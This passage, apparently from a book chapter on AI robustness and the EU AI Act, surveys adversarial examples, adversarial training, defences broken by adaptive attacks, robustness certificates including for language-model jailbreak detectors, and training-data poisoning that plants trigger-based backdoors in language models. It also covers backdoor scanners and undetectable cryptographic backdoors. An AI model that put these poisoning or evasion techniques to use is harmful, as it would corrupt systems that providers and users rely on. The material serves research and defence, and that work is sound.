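and succeeds if the model's answer for x + δ is wrong. The photographs in this test have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so x and δ each contain 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255, or about 0.03. This limit is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Here the attacker knows the whole model, may change every number slightly and is content with any wrong answer.

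### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. For one set of inputs, the total is +0.3. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so the model no longer outputs "yes".

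Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the total by 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016, which is far too little. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker could move the total by 5, while random noise would typically move it by about 0.05. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail against an attacker who chooses the sign of each change.

In a neural network the attacker gets the signs from the gradient, which tells how the loss responds to a small change in each input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed a single step:

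δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The paper took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave too much like the linear model above. That explanation is at best incomplete. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. It also found that the networks were less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one.

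Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from random noise, they generated many images that a network assigned to a class such as "cat" with over 90 per cent confidence, and estimated in how many independent directions these images vary. For a standard network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of one class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose classes extended in fewer directions were more robust, as the explanation predicts, although robust training could be causing both the robustness and the smaller number of directions.

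The same team tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, which can label a picture by comparing it with text. The set of images that matched a caption had over 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave much the same result. Training on captions instead of fixed labels had evidently not solved the problem.

### Training on the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, which looks for parameters θ with a low average loss after the attacker has done its worst to each training example:

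min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the model at the top of the leaderboard, proceed roughly like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a small random change to each.
2. With the model's parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
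3. Cut back any total change that exceeds 8/255. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
4. Keep the altered images and their original labels, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them.
5. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the model has changed.

Step 4 could fail because, once the parameters move, a different change may be the worst one, and the model could keep adapting to new attacks without becoming more robust. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the step with Danskin's theorem, by which, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst change also shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because ten steps find only an approximately worst change and many networks aren't smooth, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

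According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Robust models also need far more data. The leading model was trained on 300 million synthetic images for a task whose original training set contains 50,000 photographs.

Many companies cannot use adversarial training because they build on a model that somebody else trained. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures and contains a ready-made image model with frozen parameters. Making that image model robust this way would mean retraining the entire system. The paper instead proposes reducing the number of colour levels in a picture before the model receives it, although defences that clean up the input have a poor record.

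### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse at classifying unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, 30 robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design, although one robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. The comparison somewhat favors the robust models because the ordinary ones were trained with older recipes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average loss was 14 points where exact matches existed.

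Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it can be, and an invented example shows how. In the example, one feature of an image points to the right class 95 per cent of the time and is too prominent for an attacker to alter. A thousand faint features each point to the right class 55 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among the faint features is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, so an ordinary model will rely on them. But an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. A model that has to withstand this attack must ignore the faint features, which limits its accuracy to 95 per cent. More data or computing power would not recover the lost 4.9 percentage points, because the extra information is in features the attacker controls.

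Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 with measurements from standard image collections, which showed that images of different classes were farther apart than twice the change an attacker is permitted to make. The attacker therefore cannot turn an image of one class into an image of another, and some function exists that correctly classifies every image and every permitted alteration of it. They attributed the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find such a function.

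The two arguments are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues show that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy in some tasks, while Yang and colleagues show that this loss need not arise in common image tasks. People can recognise most of the altered photographs, which is also evidence against an unavoidable loss in these tasks. But engineers still need a way to learn a function that is both robust and accurate from a limited number of examples. Training on enough synthetic data reduces the loss. The leading robust model on the ten-class CIFAR-10 test classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly, only about a point below the standard network on the same leaderboard, though the best ordinary models reach 99.5 per cent.

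### Defences that fell

Besides adversarial training, researchers have tried detectors that reject suspicious inputs and filters that remove the attacker's changes before the input reaches the model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Defences commonly fail because they hide the gradient without removing the model's errors. If a defence rounds every colour value in an image to one of a few levels, the output stays constant under most tiny changes and jumps at a few points, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in and stops. The defence appears to work, although small changes to the image can still produce wrong answers. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find a direction by replacing it, in the gradient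 calculation, with a smooth function that behaves similarly. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They found that seven depended on obscured gradients, and broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in papers proposing new defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of them from papers that had included such attacks. Researchers may not be the best people to find weaknesses in their own defences, and they have little incentive to spend months looking.

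Researchers responded by standardising their tests. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so testers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is only an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. For some models, a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the defence's author does not need to tune. One of the four works without gradients. This standard test removed many inflated claims, and some published defences score below 1 per cent on the leaderboard.

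The RobustBench leaderboard's fixed test cannot adapt to a new defence, so a second column lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations inside an already robust network, appeared to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An adaptive attack reduced the figure to 73.10, slightly below the model's accuracy without MeanSparse. Another ten-class model appeared to improve from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent but fell to 68.94 under adaptive attack, and a model for the 100-class test followed the same pattern. In July 2026 Bunzel still gave 75.28 per cent as the best result.

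Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and RobustBench describes them as very useful but time-consuming and not standardised. Even fixed attacks take a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested on a quarter of the images to reduce this load, since each adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the model.

AI agents may reduce the skilled human work needed to break defences. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 implementations of real defences and asked for images that defeat them. The best agent in the paper's first version succeeded on 21 per cent. In a later version, several agents together broke 37 per cent, and 87 per cent of a set of simplified exercises. Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what an attacker or an auditor can automate now.

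### The best results so far

The table gives RobustBench's figures from early April 2026, using the lowest demonstrated accuracy. It includes the best ImageNet entry as Bunzel reported it in July. That entry also uses MeanSparse, and its accuracy was measured only with AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack may well lower it.

| Test and permitted change | Model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
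| 10 classes, 8/255 | Standard network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | Adversarial training as proposed in 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | Best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 100 classes, 8/255 | Best model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best ten-class result dates from 2024, but the leaderboard is incomplete. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a web-scale image collection to raise the ImageNet record by 11.4 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54 per cent under AutoAttack on ImageNet, which would be well above the leaderboard's best if both allow the same change to the images. More data and larger models clearly help adversarial training.

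Increasing the amount of training data or the size of a model helps less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4 per cent. The attacks were random changes, masks, corruptions and similar alterations, which are much milder than changes chosen to do the most damage to a model's output.

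### The distance to human performance

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes to sort inputs into ten classes, using different amounts of data, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90 per cent robust accuracy. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. They estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude is shaky, and the estimate assumes today's training methods, but it is still a convincing argument against simply waiting for bigger computers.

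The curve stops at 90 per cent partly because of a flaw in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best model had got wrong. The team judged 727 of them invalid, because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly or had come to look like something else. An attack on a robust model sometimes has to change what the picture shows, even within the 8/255 limit, and the test then counts a reasonable answer as an error. Assuming that people would recognise all the images the model got right, human accuracy came to 90.46 per cent. Without the invalid images, the model scored 79.49 per cent and people an estimated 96.46 per cent, a gap of about 17 points. The human figures come from a very small sample, and nobody designed the images to fool people, so they do not measure how people would perform under attack.

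Robust models also draw the boundaries between classes differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust models confidently disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of four models matched the human choices about half the time, while the other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time.

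The models' average agreement with participants had to be 50 per cent, because on every picture exactly one of the two models being compared agrees with a given person. The result shows only that none of the four models did better than the others. Seventeen robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with a participant 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Resistance to small changes in ordinary photographs evidently does not guarantee human-like judgement of stranger pictures.

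### A legal duty without a threat model

Article 15(5) of the AI Act names adversarial examples but does not specify what the attacker knows, which inputs they can change or by how much. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without these details. The 73.71 per cent figure holds for small photographs in ten classes, for changes of at most 8/255 in each colour value, and for the attacks tried so far.

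Results also depend on which limit a test uses. Some tests restrict the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the common limit of 0.5, an attacker who changed only one colour value could shift it by half the scale, about 16 times what the 8/255 rule allows. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models under several such rules, reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points. A provider that chooses the rule can therefore pick one that makes its model look more robust.

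An attacker usually cannot change the pixels a camera records, so they alter the object in front of it instead. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image model classified it as a speed limit sign. The stickers are plainly visible and cover a small area, so they fall outside both limits. They also have to work from different distances and angles, which makes the attack harder. The leaderboard scores do not measure resistance to this attack. The idea of a small change hardly applies to text instructions for language models.

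*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* interprets "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" in Article 15(5) as a concession that complex models cannot resist every attack. It also infers that the standard is slightly lower than for accidental faults, because providers have less control over attackers. This reading is plausible, but providers control which attacks they test against, and a lenient standard combined with a free choice of test would require very little of them. Providers that declare a level of resilience should at least state the threat model they used and who tried to break the system, with what knowledge and for how long.

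For many high-risk systems the provider will have to write that threat model itself. In the small credit formula with debts, missed payments and years in the job, the applicant with an estimated 23 per cent risk of default needs to get below 20 per cent. Claiming six years in the job instead of four lowers the estimate to 19.8 per cent. A threat model that allows only tiny changes to each input would not cover this attack, because the applicant changes one input by a lot and cannot change the record of missed payments. The provider's model needs to cover which facts an applicant can misstate and whether the bank checks them.

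A call to the employer would stop the false claim without any change to the model, but it is less certain that the call counts under Article 15(5). Paragraph 4, on accidental faults, requires technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, it is unclear whether the duty in paragraph 5 includes organisational measures. An automatic comparison with payroll records would be safer because it is a technical solution.

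## Mathematical proofs of robustness

The small credit formula, z = −3 + 4d + 0.8m − 0.1y, gives z = −2.0 for the earlier applicant without the missed payment. The bank's limit, a default risk of 20 per cent, corresponds to z = −1.39. If the applicant's debt share may be wrong by up to 0.10 and the years in the job by up to two, the worst combination of errors adds 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 to z. This raises z to −1.4 and the risk to 19.8 per cent, so no errors within these ranges can change the decision.

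A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's output. It covers every attack within that limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Passing a test shows only that a specific attack found no such change, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

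A certified output can still be wrong. For example, a model that accepts every applicant is perfectly robust because its output never changes, even if it makes mistakes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's output is both correct and certified. This gives the lower bound on robust accuracy that attack tests cannot provide.

### Bounds for a small network

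For a neural network the worst case is harder to find, because units switch on and off as the inputs change. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = 1.5 − a − b

The model answers "yes" if the output is positive, and x may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit in turn. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. Since this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot prove that the answer is always "yes".

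In fact the output never falls below 0.5. Unit a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b reaches 1 only when x is −1, so they can't both be 1. Interval bounds don't capture this connection. In a deep network, each layer starts from the overestimates of the layer before and adds its own, so the bounds soon become too wide to prove anything.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, b is 0 and the output is at least 0.5. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is also at least 0.5, so the property holds in both cases. Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the output is at least 0.5. Straight-line bounds take little computation, but they also get looser in larger networks.

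Splitting gives an exact answer if it runs for long enough, but the number of cases can double with every unit. With 300 units there may be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle, so that proving a property of the network amounts to solving the puzzle. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and a fast method for one of them would solve them all.

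Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that made up an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This property covers every input in a region, so it is much stronger than a guarantee about one recorded flight.

### What the tools can verify

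The original checks on the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools in the field's annual competition each solved all 186 of these tasks, with a limit of about two minutes per task. The winning tool, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. About a third of the tasks concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences. Without those tasks, the share is 91 per cent.

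| Task | Parameters in the network | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

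The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. In some tasks for the largest network, only one pixel can change, which leaves few units undecided. The vision transformers are far smaller, but their arithmetic is harder to bound.

The percentages are also a poor measure of how robust typical models are, because for several sets of tasks the designers removed images that a simple method could already certify. Certified accuracies are much lower. For small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, the best network that Ladner and colleagues list has a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent and classifies 57.19 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained model has an accuracy of 73.71 per cent under attack.

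Loose bounds explain almost none of this gap. The tool left only 1.34 per cent of the images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 37 per cent. The network's developers trained it to keep the bounds tight, and such training restricts what a network can learn. The loss may not be inevitable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, discusses results showing that networks verifiable with interval bounds can approximate the same functions as other networks, but the known construction probably needs an exponential number of units.

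Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. A tool that finished tenth reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the designers had removed most tasks with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result, so an output extremely close to the boundary may change from one machine to another. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

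### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's units. The system adds random noise to every value of an input, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, and p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change whose total size (the square root of the summed squares) is below

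R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

An attacker who alters the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof uses only p from the network, so it must cover the worst network consistent with p. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of size s lowers its share of winning votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the share reaches one half exactly when s equals R. Every other network with the same p keeps at least as large a share after the same shift.

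With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. A shift of 0.3 would leave at least 75 per cent of the votes. If the attacker changes only one colour value, the guarantee covers a change of 163 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes them all equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.64/√150,528, or 0.0017, in each. That is 0.42 steps, compared with the 4 or 8 steps that the leaderboard tests allow.

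Testing more noisy copies increases R only slightly. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the tester can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99993. That raises R to 1.9, or about 1.25 steps per value. Because the tester estimates p from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Adding more noise increases the certified radius but obscures the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71 per cent by cleaning each noisy copy with an image generator before classifying it, without training either model specially for the task. The cleaned images still differ somewhat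 from ordinary ones, and Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved on earlier results by training the classifier on the cleaning model's worst mistakes.

The weakness against many small changes is harder to remove. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the certifiable change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. Normally distributed noise is already about as good as any other. Cohen and colleagues had noted that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, which partly offsets the limit. If an image has twice as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of four halves the noise, so the system can use twice the σ and certify twice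 the radius. But √d also doubles, so the guarantee per value stays the same.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only how often the network is right when noise is added to its input. Methods that collect more information about the network might do better, but one such method was 100 times slower. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), even ordinary smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples to certify one input, which is impractical for large models that answer questions about pictures.

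### Language models

Existing certificates for large language models cover only very small changes to the text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o. On average, the guarantee covered changes to about two tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. When the attacker could change only text at the end, a detector built on the smaller Llama-3-8B reached an average of 6.41 tokens. Both guarantees apply to a yes-or-no decision about a request, which is much easier to certify than the text a model writes.

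Some headline figures for certified defences come from ordinary attack tests. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) have Llama-3 vote on copies of a request with random parts removed, and derive a guarantee measured by the number of tokens changed. They also report that the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent in tests, but the guarantee does not cover this result. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a probability that a similar defence will hold, assuming the attacker cannot adapt to the random changes made while the system handles a request.

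The guarantees weaken further over a conversation. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent in each turn, multiplying these probabilities gives a guarantee of only 60 per cent over ten turns and 36 per cent over twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, obtain better bounds by assuming that conversations keep some of their safety margin from turn to turn. They estimate how much is kept from samples, so the bounds depend on those estimates. Their main experiments allow edits of five characters. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rephrases a request or leads up to it gradually.

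Direct verification has made less progress. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, repeatedly multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. The product forms a curved surface, and a flat bound that fits one side of it leaves a gap on the other. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine two such bounds in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* to reduce false alarms, which are errors that the bounds allow but the model would never make. They tested ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The best known is TinyBERT, a deliberately small language model. No published proof appears to cover the free-form answers of a frontier model.

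### What a certificate is worth under the AI Act

A certificate can settle whether an adversarial example exists within a given limit around a given input, which is one question under Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The usual limits do not cover the stickers on the stop sign or a new scanner that changes every image in a hospital. Certified accuracy is an average over test inputs, so it can fall when the population changes. The provider can avoid this problem by computing a certificate for each input in use and sending uncertified inputs to a person. Computing each certificate may take seconds for a small network.

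A provider that chooses a model because it is easy to certify may also violate another part of the same article. Paragraph 1 requires appropriate accuracy as well as robustness, and few purposes would justify a model that gets 43 per cent of ordinary pictures wrong. It would be odd to read the Act in a way that favours that model over one that has no proof of robustness but is much more accurate and has a strong record under attack.

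Proofs about whole regions of inputs are more useful to a provider. The bank's network with twenty inputs has 12,301 parameters, about as many as one of the aircraft networks. The bank could try to prove that, for all applicants with plausible figures, another missed payment never lowers the estimated risk. This is harder with twenty inputs than with the aircraft networks' five, and the verification tool might not finish the proof. If the property is false, though, the tool may find an applicant for whom it fails, so the engineers would know what to fix. A provider would have some difficulty arguing that verifying networks of this size is beyond the state of the art.

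Somebody still has to turn "as resilient as possible" into properties that a tool can prove, and technical standards could supply them.

In aviation, engineers have already written down some of these properties. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed the competition's networks for estimating the remaining life of parts. The properties include stability when sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent, and estimates that move in the right direction as readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report on such methods in 2023.

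EASA had earlier worked with the company Daedalean on "learning assurance", a process for showing that a trained network is fit for use on board. EASA is now writing rules on trustworthy AI, which its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* link to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It opened a three-month consultation on a first proposal in November 2025, with a second proposal planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). No regulator appears to have accepted a robustness proof as sufficient for approval. Such a proof would cover only the network, and a collision warning can also fail because a sensor gives the wrong position for the other aircraft.

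## Tampered training data and leaks of data or models

An adversarial example exploits an error that a model already makes. Someone who can tamper with the training data can add errors of their own choosing. Suppose an insider at the bank slips 50 invented borrowers into the old loan records, all with the same made-up employer and all repaying in full. The small credit formula now has one more term:

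z = −3 + 4d + 0.8m − 0.1y + wt

Here t is 1 if the application names the made-up employer and 0 otherwise. During training, w starts at 0 and each record lowers it in proportion to (p − outcome) × t, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The invented borrowers' records all lower w. The honest records all have t = 0, so they do not change w, however many the bank has. If w falls to −3, the applicant with an estimated default risk of 23 per cent can lower that estimate to 1.5 per cent by naming the made-up employer.

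The employer's name is a trigger, and the behaviour tied to it is a backdoor. Tests on honest applications cannot reveal the backdoor because none of them contains the trigger. An auditor who read this formula would notice w, but a neural network can spread the same association over thousands of parameters.

### How few examples are enough

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that text, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the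 larger ones were generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

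Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not settle whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a backdoor planted only in the pretraining data can survive post-training on clean data.

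Adding clean training data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

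This experiment relies on hidden patterns that pass between copies of the same model, but the effect can also occur without them. The researchers also trained a small image classifier on digits with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labelled 7. It then classified 9.8 per cent of other patched digits as 7. After they added clean images of the mislabelled digits, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

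Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task and leave the trigger. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂))

where n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ the number of clean ones, and q how closely the two kinds of task match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how easily training attributes the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean ones. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

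The formula does not explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, the second language model the team tested, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The language models were also small, and the team only fine-tuned them. Still, the findings undermine a common safety check, which is to train a model on a suspicious batch of data and see whether anything bad happens.

### Filtering, provenance and scanning

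A filter on training data does not have to catch every poisoned document. Since 100 documents had no effect in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, removing 150 of the 250 would probably have been enough. But an attacker who expects to lose 60 per cent of the documents can post 625 so that 250 remain. The filter also has to recognise the poison, which it cannot do when the poison is a list of numbers.

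Provenance records show where each item came from and, with cryptographic fingerprints, whether anyone has changed it since. They suit the bank well because it can compare every repayment record with its own accounts, which the insider would also have to falsify. They help less with text from the web, where the source may be dishonest even if it is recorded correctly.

A company that buys a ready-made model or builds on one usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. The AI Act's duty on "model poisoning" covers this case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a programme on such detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The research teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical oddities, which is fast but works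 less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful.

Four detectors perfectly distinguished poisoned language models from clean ones when the backdoors worked at least 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' performance varied widely and was at worst close to guessing. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, because an accidental shortcut can look much like a planted trigger. Removing a backdoor is even harder than detecting one, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to the model an unsolved problem.

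Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a backdoor scanner for models whose parameters are public. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised, then scores recurring fragments as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code. It adds that the method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

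The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists measures against each of these attacks but accepts that providers cannot eliminate the risks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank outsources the training of its loan model, and the supplier then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

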